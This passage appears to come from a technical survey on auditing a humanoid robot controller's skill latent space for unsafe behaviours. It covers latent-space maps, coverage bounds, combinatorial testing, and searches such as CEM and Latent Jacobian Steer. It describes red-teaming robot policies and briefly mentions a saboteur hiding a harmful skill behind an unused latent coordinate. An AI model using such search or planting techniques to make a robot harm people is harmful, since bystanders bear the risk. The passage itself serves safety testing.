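Datres and colleagues found support for this account in simulated navigation and in a real-robot task with two valid solutions. They also found that standard simulated benchmarks rarely offer several distinct valid actions in the same state, so a policy that looks smooth on them may behave differently when trained on more varied data. Their analysis covers single decisions, but physics can add more jumps over a whole rollout, because a slightly different step may decide whether the robot falls. An arc between two safe skills can therefore pass through an unsafe stretch, which an auditor who runs only the midpoint could easily miss.

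### Maps of the latent space

Nobody can draw 256 dimensions, so researchers compress the latents into two or three. The best-known method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding). For each latent i, it turns the distances to the other latents into probabilities of being neighbors:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between latents i and j, σᵢ sets the width of the neighborhood around i, and the sum runs over all latents except i. The algorithm computes similar numbers for dots on a page, then moves the dots to make the two sets of numbers match as closely as possible.

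Li and colleagues plotted BFM-Zero's latents with t-SNE, and similar movements clustered together. A plot made with UMAP, a related method, had separate regions for dancing and for falling and getting up. To check the grouping numerically, they averaged the latents for each type of movement and assigned every clip to the nearest average. This gave the right type 78.8% of the time, so the clusters are not just an artifact of the plotting method. This accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the averages were computed from the same clips and many clips came from the same recording.

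Zeng and colleagues used a simpler map. They multiplied each latent by a random matrix to get a three-dimensional vector, then scaled it to length one. Five selected movements appeared as smooth paths on a sphere, with walking forward and walking backward on opposite sides. A random projection does not group points into clusters, so it is less likely than t-SNE to exaggerate them, but latents that are far apart can be mapped to the same point.

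*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that two distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot can come from well-separated groups or from data with hardly any grouping. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the t-SNE formula multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The plot therefore stays the same, even though a large C makes all the points almost equally far apart.

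This matters for skill latents because random points in high dimensions are almost equally far apart. Any two random latents on BFM-Zero's sphere are about 23 units apart, give or take 3%. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and got very different plots by making carefully chosen changes of about 1% to the distances. UMAP was also very unstable on these data.

t-SNE shows outliers even less reliably, and an unsafe skill may well be an outlier. However extreme a point is, t-SNE cannot place it further from the other points than about 3.3 times the width of the group they form, and in practice the ratio seldom exceeds 0.2. When Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions where they vary most, kept them mostly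 separate. It would not help with a map of random Gaussian latents, though, because they vary equally in every direction.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are clearly present, as *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) shows with real examples. Tuning the settings didn't solve the problem, because a better score on t-SNE's objective can go with a worse picture of the clusters.

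Even a perfect map of the latents would not identify the dangerous ones. In the sixteen-dimensional example, the latents form one round cloud, and no gap separates the unsafe ones at its edge from the rest. Coloring the dots by severity would help in the original version if the map happened to preserve the diagonal, but it would hardly ever help in the needle version.

### Sorting and naming the rollouts

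An auditor can group the rollouts instead of the latents, since harm depends on what the robot does. Zeng and colleagues described each moment of a movement by 64 numbers, including the height and tilt of the trunk and the position and speed of every joint. They sorted 200,000 moments into 2,000 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster center and moves each center to the average of its items. They used the clusters to compare training sets, and they caution that the result depends on the motions used to build the clusters and that rare behaviors may be missing. K-means also assigns every new item to a cluster, however odd the item is. An auditor should therefore watch the rollouts furthest from their cluster centers as well as a typical one from each cluster.

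Clusters can match the categories that people use. Omidshafiei and colleagues collected 100 rollouts from each of four saved hide-and-seek policies, which people had already labeled with names such as "fort building" and "ramp use". They shuffled the rollouts and trained a model to group them using only the recorded states and actions. The groups corresponded well to the human labels. A behavior that appears once in 100,000 rollouts would be much harder to identify this way.

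For noise-driven policies, *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) proposes learning the groups directly. It applies DIAYN's idea to a trained policy by adding a latent that guides the choice of noise vectors. This could give an auditor a set of distinct behaviors to watch instead of hundreds of random ones, although a rare behavior might not get a latent of its own.

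Someone then has to name the groups. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, for much of this work. The model explains each failed run, and an algorithm clusters the explanations to find recurring kinds of failure. The method produced consistent categories for robot manipulation, indoor navigation and driving. But it starts from runs already known to have failed, and an auditor of a skill latent space has to find those first. The model can also misread a scene, as most models in the *WAtcher* tests did when they flagged safe cuts along with hazardous ones.

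A label can include timing as well as a name. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) labeled 3,180 rollouts with a timeline of the robot's actions. It also labeled each failed rollout with one of ten failure types and the earliest time the mistake became apparent. A fixed list of types makes rollouts easier to count and compare, but an auditor using one needs a way to record a danger that fits none of the types.

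Labels also hide variation within a skill. Li and colleagues gave BFM-Zero the latent for standing still with both arms stretched out, and anyone watching an undisturbed rollout would label it that way. When someone shoved the robot hard from behind, the same latent had it pull in its arms and take several rapid, running steps before slowing down and returning to the pose. Those steps would matter to a person standing in front of the robot, so the auditor should note in the label whether the skill was tested with pushes.

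### Dangers missing from the criterion

A person watching rollouts can notice dangers that the severity score does not measure. If the score for the G1 counts only contact between the trunk and the floor, the walking skill with the swinging fist scores perfectly, but a viewer would probably object to it at once. Omidshafiei and colleagues recall that in the hide-and-seek research, inspecting the agents' movements revealed that some had learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics.

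A program can then measure the patterns that people notice. *FailureSpot* (2026) examined failed robot runs and found three recurring patterns, including one in which the robot kept producing almost the same actions while the task went on failing. Based on these observations, it built a failure detector that uses the size of the actions and their consistency over time. It also found that different policies tend to fail in different ways, so a list of dangers from one robot controller may not apply to another.

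Patil and colleagues point out that stored rollouts can be rescored for a different goal with no further robot runs, so an auditor can add a new danger to the criterion without restarting the audit. For example, an auditor who notices the swinging fist in one video can score every stored rollout for hand speed at head height, provided the recordings include the arms.

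## Coverage: how much of the space has been tried

Suppose that an auditor draws 1,000 latents from the prior, runs the G1 once with each and finds every rollout safe. That limits how common unsafe skills can be. If the unsafe-skill probability is p, then n independent rollouts are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The result is a 95% upper bound because if p were larger than 3/n, a run of n safe rollouts would happen less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 rollouts, the bound is 0.3%. A fleet that makes a million skill calls a day, with latents drawn from the prior, could therefore pass the test and still make up to 3,000 unsafe calls a day.

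In the sixteen-dimensional example, the true probability is 3.4 in a million. Bringing the bound down to that level takes about 880,000 safe rollouts, or 102 days of movement at ten seconds each, though simulators can run many in parallel. An auditor who ran that many would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe skill.

The bound is the same in 16 dimensions as in 256, and it works equally well for the needle version, because it uses only the verdict on each rollout. It does require a fresh random latent and starting state every time. Running one latent 1,000 times reveals a lot about that latent and almost nothing about the rest. The judge also has to catch every unsafe rollout. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If one of the n rollouts turns out to be unsafe, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. ("Estimating the probability of a rare unsafe skill" covers ways to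 get a precise figure with fewer rollouts.)

### Dividing the space into cells

A random sample leaves gaps. To look for them, an auditor can divide the latent space into cells and count how many contain a test. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed this for image classifiers in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from it, and divided each latent coordinate into k sections of equal probability. With κ coordinates there are k^κ cells, and a test set reaches full coverage when every cell contains at least one test.

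For handwritten digits, dividing each of eight coordinates into three sections gives 6,561 cells. Images of a single digit filled between 14% and 30% of the cells, and all ten digits together filled 84%. An older measure, the share of neurons that the tests activate, was about 73% for each digit and for all ten together, so it could not distinguish a varied test set from a narrow one.

A skill latent space doesn't need the autoencoder, since its latents are already inputs to the policy and the auditor knows the prior. Any skill latent that the system accepts is also a legitimate test, while a generated image may not be. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that keeping generated inputs meaningful is often difficult for methods of this type. When Byun and Rayadurgam generated digits from random latents, they threw out 337 of 1,000 apparent failures because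 the image was too confusing or had the wrong label.

The number of cells is a bigger problem. Three sections per coordinate give 43 million cells in the sixteen-dimensional example and about 10¹²² for BFM-Zero's 256 coordinates. Even full coverage can miss unsafe skills. Suppose the auditor tests each of the 43 million cells at its median, setting every coordinate to −0.97, 0 or 0.97. The highest severity comes from setting all sixteen to 0.97, and it is 3.87, below the threshold of 4.5. The cell around that latent also contains unsafe skills, which this test misses.

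Using four sections would put the medians of the outer sections at ±1.15 and create 4.3 billion cells, exactly one of which would have an unsafe median. The auditor could instead go back to three sections and test a random latent in each cell. This would find about 146 unsafe skills on average, but 43 million ordinary random draws would find just as many.

### Covering pairs of coordinates

Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests because it covers every combination of sections for a few coordinates at a time, rather than for all coordinates at once. Under pairwise coverage, every combination of sections from any two coordinates must appear in at least one test. The sixteen coordinates form 120 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of sections, so there are 1,080 combinations to cover.

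With sixteen coordinates, a single rollout covers 120 pairs of values, and 18 well-chosen rollouts can cover every pair. The method uses an orthogonal array, a standard table that covers every pair of values for four coordinates in nine rollouts. To extend it to sixteen, the auditor can arrange the coordinates in a four-by-four square. For the first nine rollouts, the auditor gives all the coordinates in a row the same value and applies the table to the four rows. For the other nine, the auditor does the same with the columns. Any two coordinates lie in different rows or different columns, so at least one of the two sets covers every pair of their values.

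Eighteen rollouts also establish much less than 43 million would. Pairwise coverage guarantees that, for any two coordinates, some test puts both in their top sections, but the other fourteen can be anywhere. If those fourteen are at zero, the severity is 0.48. The method relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve only a few factors at once. In ordinary software, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), interactions between few parameters do account for most failures.

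For skill latents, whether a danger involves few coordinates or many can depend on the choice of axes. The danger in the example involves all sixteen coordinates, but if the auditor rotated the axes so that the first ran along the diagonal, the severity would equal the first coordinate. In a forward-backward model the axes are largely arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect dangers to line up with them.

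*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) applied combinatorial testing to image generators whose latent spaces have 8 to 30 coordinates. Its method, CIT4DNN, divides each coordinate into 20 sections. Covering every combination of sections took 528 to 832 tests for all pairs of coordinates, and about 13,500 to 29,700 for all sets of three.

CIT4DNN can also target latents of unusual length. The auditor specifies a range of lengths, and a solver finds latents within that range that fall in the required sections. Dola and colleagues tested lengths that occur in only about one random draw in 10,000. CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination in eight minutes or less. After an hour, random sampling had drawn between 0.5 and 1.7 billion latents and covered only 85% to 97% of the combinations.

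Dola and colleagues counted a test as a fault if two networks trained on the same data disagreed about it. For handwritten digits, the share of faults rose from 5% at ordinary lengths to 20% at the rarest. The share rose less in three other datasets and stayed the same in a fifth, of simulated driving.

Targeting latents of unusual length would help in the sixteen-dimensional example. Only 0.3% of random latents are longer than 6, but they include about half of the unsafe ones. Roughly one in 1,600 of these long latents is unsafe, compared with one in 294,000 overall. Targeting length would also help in the needle version, which has the same unsafe latents, but it can't help with BFM-Zero, whose latents all have the same length.

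*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs, which may not expose any weakness. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) start from the latent of a known image and move it part of the way toward images of other classes. With equal budgets, this found more failures, and more varied ones, than CIT4DNN. An auditor could do something similar by starting from the latent for standing and moving toward those for running, kicking and lying down. This would test only the neighborhoods of skills the auditor already knows, so it could not support a claim to have covered the space.

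### What a coverage percentage is worth

An audit that covers 90% of the cells may find more or fewer than 90% of the dangers. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) compared several coverage scores with the share of faults that a test set revealed, using seven image networks. The two were strongly related, but the relationship was usually nonlinear, and its shape varied widely between networks. The paper concluded that a coverage score cannot be used directly as a measure of the ability to detect faults.

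To fix this, they fitted a separate curve for each network, using faults found in its training data. One of the scores they tested this way was the latent-space measure from *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023), which CIT4DNN builds on. Predictions from this measure were typically off by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor of skill latents has no list of known faults to use this way, but could create one by planting faults on purpose, as described in "Testing whether an audit finds what is there".

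*Input Distribution Coverage* also leaves out latent coordinates that encode nothing. In a dataset of simple shapes, for example, one of the six coordinates had no visible effect on the image. Leaving out one coordinate of a skill latent would divide the number of cells by three. But this shortcut could miss sabotage, because a saboteur could tie a harmful skill to extreme values of a coordinate that otherwise does nothing.

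### When a finite set of tests can prove safety

A safe test proves nothing about the other latents in its cell unless severity changes slowly with z. The usual way to state this is a *Lipschitz condition*. For some fixed number L and every pair of latents,

|S(z) − S(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖

Here the auditor fixes the starting state and removes any other randomness, so each latent z has a single severity S(z). If a rollout shows that S(z) is below the danger threshold c, then every latent in the open ball of radius (c − S(z))/L around z is also safe. If the balls around the tested latents together contain every latent the system accepts, then all of those latents are safe from that starting state.

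In the original version of the example, severity rises fastest along the diagonal, by exactly 1 per unit of distance, so L is 1. The zero vector scores 0, which is 4.5 below the threshold, so a single rollout there shows that every latent shorter than 4.5 is safe. About four in five draws from the prior fall inside this ball, and the mildest unsafe skill lies on its edge.

An auditor will rarely know L this exactly. If the auditor could show only that L is at most 10, the same rollout would clear a radius of 0.45, and clearing every latent up to length 4 would take more than 100 trillion rollouts. The number grows so fast because halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2 once for every dimension, which is a factor of 65,536 in 16 dimensions and about 10⁷⁷ in 256.

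Measuring slopes between sampled latents doesn't give a safe value of L either, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. In the needle version, nearly all measured slopes are zero, yet no finite L exists because severity jumps from 0 to 5. The constraints in LSD and METRA don't give a value for L because they limit how fast φ changes from state to state, not how fast behavior changes with z. A safe L has to come from analyzing the network and the physics, which is covered in "Proving a property over a whole region of skills".

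### Falls, contact and sudden changes

A robot that can fall or bump into things may have no usable L. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies how a policy's total cost changes when the network's parameters, θ, change slightly. The gap between two runs that begin almost identically can grow roughly like e^(λt) after t steps. The largest such growth rate, λ, is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*. It is typically positive in chaotic systems, and it can also be positive when a system balances at an unstable point, like a pole standing on end.

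The total cost J(θ) gives less weight to later steps, multiplying by a factor γ each time. If λ is larger than −log γ, the gap grows faster than the weights shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that the cost then satisfies

|J(θ) − J(θ′)| ≤ C‖θ − θ′‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ

for θ′ close to θ and some constant C. Since α is below 1, this is weaker than a Lipschitz condition, and they give an example in which no larger exponent works. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. Making the parameter change 1,000 times smaller then only halves the limit on the change in cost. In a covering argument, the radius that a test clears would shrink about a thousandfold whenever its margin to the threshold halved.

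To check this in simulation, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the parameters and plotted the variance of the cost against the size of the noise on log-log axes. A slope near 2 indicates that the cost is smooth, and a lower slope indicates that it is rough. The slope was 1.98 for an ordinary pendulum and far below 2 for the one-legged hopper, a robot that has to land and balance. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated an exponent of about 0.43. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) argues that such sensitivity is common in standard control tasks.

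All of this concerns network parameters, so extending it to skill latents is an inference, though a natural one. In a simple network, the first layer multiplies z by a matrix and adds the result to its biases, so changing z has the same effect as changing those biases. But the biases are a small part of the network, and the cost function may be smoother in those directions than in others. An auditor could test the inference by repeating the slope measurement with noise added to the latent.

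The theorem also applies to runs that never end. Wang and colleagues note that the cost is smooth over a finite run if the physics is differentiable. A ten-second rollout would then have a finite L, but L could be enormous. With λ = 0.1, a tiny difference could grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, over 500 steps. Contact can also make the physics non-differentiable, since a foot either catches the edge of a stair or clears it.

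A good controller usually corrects small differences instead of amplifying them. That would fit the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose G1 controller mostly kept succeeding when they rotated its latents at random. But small differences matter more when the robot is about to fall or is just touching something, and a safety audit depends on those moments.

### An archive of behaviors

An auditor may prefer to count behaviors instead of latents, since two distant latents can produce the same walk. A *quality-diversity archive* does this with a grid based on measurements of the rollout. For the G1, the grid could divide the lowest trunk height and the highest speed of either hand into ten ranges each, making 100 cells. Each rollout goes into the cell matching its measurements, and each cell keeps the latent with the highest severity so far. A search algorithm then modifies latents from the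 archive and runs the results, looking for ones that fill an empty cell or exceed the severity in an occupied one.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such an archive to find environments in which robot models fail. They varied 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors. They reduced the model's internal activations at the start of each run to two dimensions, which they divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The search's objective was to maximize the sum of the highest failure rate found in each cell, so finding the same failure again in the same cell added nothing.

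To use this method for skills, an auditor would replace the surroundings with latents. Zhao and colleagues wanted some successful runs to train on, so they gave a score of zero to any surroundings in which the model failed all four attempts. An auditor would drop that rule, because it would discard the most reliably dangerous latents. Zhao and colleagues also recorded the activations at the start of the run, when a skill that goes wrong after eight seconds might look just like a harmless one. An auditor would need to record them later in the run as well.

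The share of filled cells is hard to interpret. If the cell for a very low trunk and a very fast hand is empty, the combination may be physically impossible, or the search may have missed the skill that produces it. With only two measurements, a punch and a wave at the same hand speed can share a cell, and the archive keeps only the one with the higher severity score. More measurements would separate more behaviors, but they would also multiply the number of cells.

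### The chance of something new

With random draws, the auditor can estimate how much remains unseen without knowing how many kinds of behavior exist. Suppose 1,000 random rollouts of the G1, all safe by the auditor's criterion, fall into these kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of behavior | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Standing | 430 |
| Walking | 290 |
| Turning | 160 |
| Crouching | 80 |
| Lying down | 35 |
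| Crawling | 1 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1 |
| High kick | 1 |
| Cartwheel | 1 |
| Headstand | 1 |

The *Good-Turing estimate* is an estimate of the chance that the next random rollout will show a kind of behavior that is not in the table. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of rollouts, which here is 5/1,000, or roughly 0.5%. Kinds seen only once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many others were missed.

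*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) analyzes the estimate's error and gives a bias of at most 1/n. With the counts from the table, the paper's formula for the squared error gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The paper also quotes an earlier error bound that holds with any chosen probability, but at 95% probability and 1,000 rollouts it allows an error of more than 2, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

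*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find flaws. It treats each input as an animal caught in a survey, and the program's resulting behavior as the animal's species. If no flaw has appeared so far, the first one would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a flaw cannot exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer favored inputs similar to those that had already been productive.

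For the table, this reasoning puts the unsafe-skill probability at 0.5% or less, while the 3/n bound gives 0.3% with a stated confidence. The 3/n bound is therefore better when the auditor already knows what to count as unsafe. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for dangers missing from the criterion, because it gives the probability of meeting a kind of behavior that no one has yet had a chance to judge.

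The estimate depends on how the auditor sorts the rollouts. Combining the high kick, cartwheel and headstand into "acrobatics" leaves only two kinds seen once, and the estimate falls to 0.2%. If every rollout counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. If the auditor sorts the rollouts only into safe and unsafe, and neither kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero. In the sixteen-dimensional example, 1,000 random rollouts sorted this way would usually give an estimate of zero, even though the space contains unsafe skills.

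Coverage also depends on where the latents come from. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's inputs reflect the fuzzer's randomness, whereas a software company needs to know what its users will encounter. They divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of user reports, and present the result as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect unseen in testing.

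That bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, this rose to 89% of samples. An auditor with one set of rollouts should therefore allow a margin above the estimate.

For a robot, the equivalent of user reports is a log of the latents that the high-level controller actually sent and the behavior that resulted. The auditor has to restart the count after a repair, because the repair may reveal behavior that the failure had hidden. For example, if a skill makes the G1 fall after three seconds, the auditor can't see what the robot would have done in the eighth second.

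## Searching the latent space for unsafe skills

Running random latents on the G1 shows which skills are common. An auditor looking for a rare one can use the rollouts so far to decide which latent to try next. If the auditor fixes the starting state and removes any other randomness, this becomes an optimization problem:

maximize S(z) over the latents z that the system accepts

If rollouts vary, the auditor can average severity over several starting states, using the same states for every latent so that none scores higher just because of an unlucky start.

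The limit on z is necessary because the search would otherwise move toward high severity even among latents that no controller could send. For BFM-Zero, rescaling each candidate to length 16 is enough. A Gaussian prior has no boundary, so the auditor has to discourage unlikely latents in some other way. Corso and colleagues describe a score that combines severity and likelihood, using a weight that the user chooses. They also describe a search that ignores likelihood until it finds a failure, then looks for the most likely failure. For skills, this would mean finding any unsafe latent and then moving back toward the origin, ideally ending at the mildest unsafe skill.

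### Sample, select, refit

The simplest search draws latents at random and keeps the one with the highest severity, much as Patil and colleagues looked for golden tickets. This requires no assumptions about how severity changes across the space, but in the sixteen-dimensional example it takes nearly 300,000 rollouts on average to find an unsafe skill.

The *cross-entropy method*, or CEM, concentrates the sampling where severity is high. An auditor might draw 1,000 latents from the prior, run them and keep the 100 with the highest severity. The auditor then calculates the mean and spread of each coordinate among those 100, draws the next 1,000 latents from a Gaussian with these values, and repeats. In the original version of the example, the rounds would typically go like this:

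| Round | Average severity | Unsafe latents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 137 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 752 |

The auditor will probably find an unsafe skill in the second round, within 2,000 rollouts. By the fourth round, about half of the latents have larger norms than 99.9% of draws from the prior, so without a limit on the norm, the search soon leaves the region that training covered.

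Small changes to the method can make it fail. Suppose the auditor also fits the correlations between coordinates, which sounds like an improvement. The 100 best latents have similar severities, so the new Gaussian is narrow along the diagonal, with a spread of 0.41 instead of 1. The second round therefore raises the average by only 0.41 times as much as the first, and each later round shrinks the gain by the same factor. The average severity levels off at

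1.755 / (1 − 0.411) ≈ 3.0

where 1.755 is the gain from the first round. This is below the best of 1,000 random draws, and extra rounds wouldn't help. Setting a minimum spread prevents the stall. With a minimum of 0.5 in every direction, the search reaches unsafe skills in the fourth round.

In the needle version, every sample in a typical round scores zero, so the "best" 100 are chosen arbitrarily and the next Gaussian is much like the last. After four rounds, the search has about a 1% chance of having found an unsafe skill, the same as 4,000 random draws.

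Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the torso of a real G1 controlled by BFM-Zero. With the usual latent for standing on one leg, the robot lost stability and hit something within five seconds. Starting from that latent, they used CEM in simulation to find another that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds, without changing the network. An auditor could use the same kind of search to find latents that make the robot lose its balance. The failure of the usual latent also shows that a skill can become unsafe when the robot carries a load.

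### Following the slope

In the original version of the example, measuring slopes is even faster. A traversal finds the direction of the diagonal with only 17 rollouts, one at the zero vector and one a small step along each coordinate. One more rollout, just over 4.5 units along the diagonal, is unsafe. This method doesn't work in the needle version, which has no slopes to follow.

For BFM-Zero, measuring the slopes this way takes 257 rollouts, and the auditor has to repeat the measurement as the latent changes. A differentiable simulator, or a learned model of the robot's motion, can calculate all the slopes at once by tracing how a small change in z affects each action and each later state. But the calculation multiplies the effects of hundreds of steps, so the chaotic growth described under "Coverage" can make the slopes too large to be useful. The slopes can also be zero until the moment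 of contact. For diffusion policies, Wagenmaker and colleagues note that tracing gradients back through all the denoising steps takes a lot of compute and is numerically unstable.

With a forward-backward model, the auditor can write a reward for the danger itself, such as a low trunk and a fast hand, and calculate a latent directly with the prompting formula. That latent may be far less dangerous than the worst one in the space. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) proposes searching the latent space for behaviors that score higher on the reward than the one prompting returns, partly because the formula represents some rewards inaccurately. Some dangers can't be prompted for at all. BFM-Zero's backward network, for example, receives only the state of the robot's own body, so no latent matches a reward that depends on a door, a contact force or a person standing nearby.

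Slopes also differ greatly between directions. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) measured how small changes to a 28-entry noise vector altered a robot arm's actions. The strongest eight directions accounted for at least 97.9% of the response in three diffusion policies and for 84.2% to 98.1% in three policies of a related type, compared with the 29% expected if all directions mattered equally. Letting a learning algorithm control only those eight raised one diffusion policy's success rate from 71.6% to 87.8%, though each condition had only one training run.

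An auditor could find many behaviors quickly by first searching the latent directions that most strongly affect the robot's actions. But Ni and colleagues caution that a direction with a weak effect may still matter near contact, where a few millimeters can determine whether the robot touches something.

### A learned policy that picks latents

The searches so far look for one latent to hold for a whole rollout. An auditor can also train a second policy that picks a new latent at every decision, with severity as its reward. The noise-steering method of Wagenmaker and colleagues would work here because it doesn't need the controller's weights. The result shows what a badly chosen or malicious high-level controller could make the robot do, which may be more than any single latent could make it do.

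Such a policy can easily choose noise vectors that are unlikely under the prior. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) applied the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues to the simulated half-cheetah, allowing noise vectors up to length 100, and found that the vectors grew during training while performance fell. Their alternative starts from an ordinary noise vector ε and learns a change Δ to add to it, while keeping the average of ‖Δ‖² below a limit δ. A penalty weight rises when the average exceeds δ and falls when it is well below δ.

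The value of δ largely determines what a search can find. Simsir and Oguz used 0.35 in most of their experiments. In the sixteen-dimensional example, adding the most harmful constant change within this limit would raise the chance of an unsafe latent from 3.4 to about 46 in a million. A search with this limit would be a fair test of a controller that stays close to the prior. An auditor worried about a controller that can send any latent would need a much looser limit.

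### Latent Jacobian Steer

The clearest evidence that the choice of search matters comes from BFM-Zero. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) tried to get the frozen G1 controller to perform tasks with objects, though it had been trained without any. In simulation, the robot had to climb over a hurdle, lift a sliding shutter and pass under it, or carry a cube to a door and use it to open the door.

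For each task, they wrote a sequence of physical results for the robot to achieve. In the shutter task, the robot must put both palms under the shutter, lift it, get its head and torso through, get its whole body through, and stand up on the far side. A score measures how close the robot is to the next result, but nothing prescribes its movements.

The difficulty is that nobody knows which latent moves a hand five centimeters to the left. It is much easier to propose a change in the joints. The method therefore searches over changes to the 29 joint targets and converts each one into a change of latent. The conversion uses the policy's *Jacobian*, J, a table of 29 × 256 slopes that describes how each joint target responds to each coordinate of z at that moment. For a proposed joint change Δu, the method picks the latent change Δz that minimizes

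‖JΔz − Δu‖² + λ²‖Δz‖²

The first term is small when the joints move as proposed. The second discourages large changes to the latent, and λ sets how strongly. The solution is

Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ Δu

where I is the identity matrix. This is called a *damped inverse*. The method adds Δz to the current latent, rescales the result to length 16 and gives it to the controller, which still chooses every action.

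The damping matters when some combinations of joints barely respond to the latent. If a combination responds with strength s, the method achieves a fraction s²/(s² + λ²) of the proposed change. In the shutter runs, the median strength was 0.048 and λ was 0.02, so a typical combination made about 85% of the proposed movement. A combination with a strength of 0.005 would make only 6%, because the full movement would need a very large change in the latent.

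At each decision, CEM tries 1,024 candidates, including leaving the latent unchanged, over four rounds. The simulator runs each candidate for 0.8 seconds from the same saved state. The robot then follows the best one for 0.4 seconds before the next decision. The search can use up to 30 decisions for each required result, or almost seven hours of simulated movement.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared this with two other searches that used the same scores, optimizer and budget. One changed the 256 latent coordinates directly, and the other added corrections to the joint targets, bypassing the latent. They ran each search ten times with different random seeds. They then ran ten more seeds with two additions. If the robot failed to achieve a result, the search tried again with a new seed or went back to an earlier stage, and the simulator tested every candidate under four settings of friction,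 mass, motor strength and control delay. The table gives completed runs out of ten, first without these additions and then with them:

| Search | Hurdle | Shutter | Door with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian method | 3, then 10 | 7, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
| Direct latent search | 1, then 6 | 0, then 6 | 6, then 10 |
| Joint corrections | 3, then 7 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 2 |

On the shutter, direct latent search got both palms into position in only one of its first ten runs. The joint corrections could place the hands but upset the robot's balance. In the best of those runs, the robot crawled under the shutter on its torso and did not stand back up.

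Reducing 256 dimensions to 29 does not by itself explain the Jacobian method's advantage. A search over 29 random latent directions never completed any of the three tasks. A search over the 29 directions that the Jacobian identifies, but without the damped inverse to balance their strengths, completed the shutter task in three of ten runs.

### What a failed search means

The first direct latent search failed in all ten attempts, so an auditor who had run only that search could have wrongly concluded that the controller can't lift a shutter. Ten failures show with 95% confidence that this particular search succeeds less than 26% of the time, but they don't rule out any skill the latent space might contain.

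The direct search still failed every time when Swaminathan and colleagues made its steps about three times smaller and three times larger, so an obviously bad setting wasn't the cause either. Replacing CEM with MPPI, which averages all the candidates but gives better ones more weight, produced three successes in ten. The retries and randomized physics later produced six, but those runs also used more computing and different seeds, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

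They also trained a policy to choose latents, on one seed only, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same score as the reward. It did no better, achieving none of the first four results after 1.3 million training steps. The Jacobian method achieved all four on that seed in about 700,000 simulated steps, though training steps and search steps aren't directly comparable.

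Swaminathan and colleagues also applied their search to another humanoid controller, SONIC, on the shutter task. Even after they changed the optimizer, noise and damping, the robot's best run raised the shutter to only 41.5 of the required 75 centimeters before it collapsed into a low, unstable posture. It is unclear whether SONIC lacks the skill or another search would find it.

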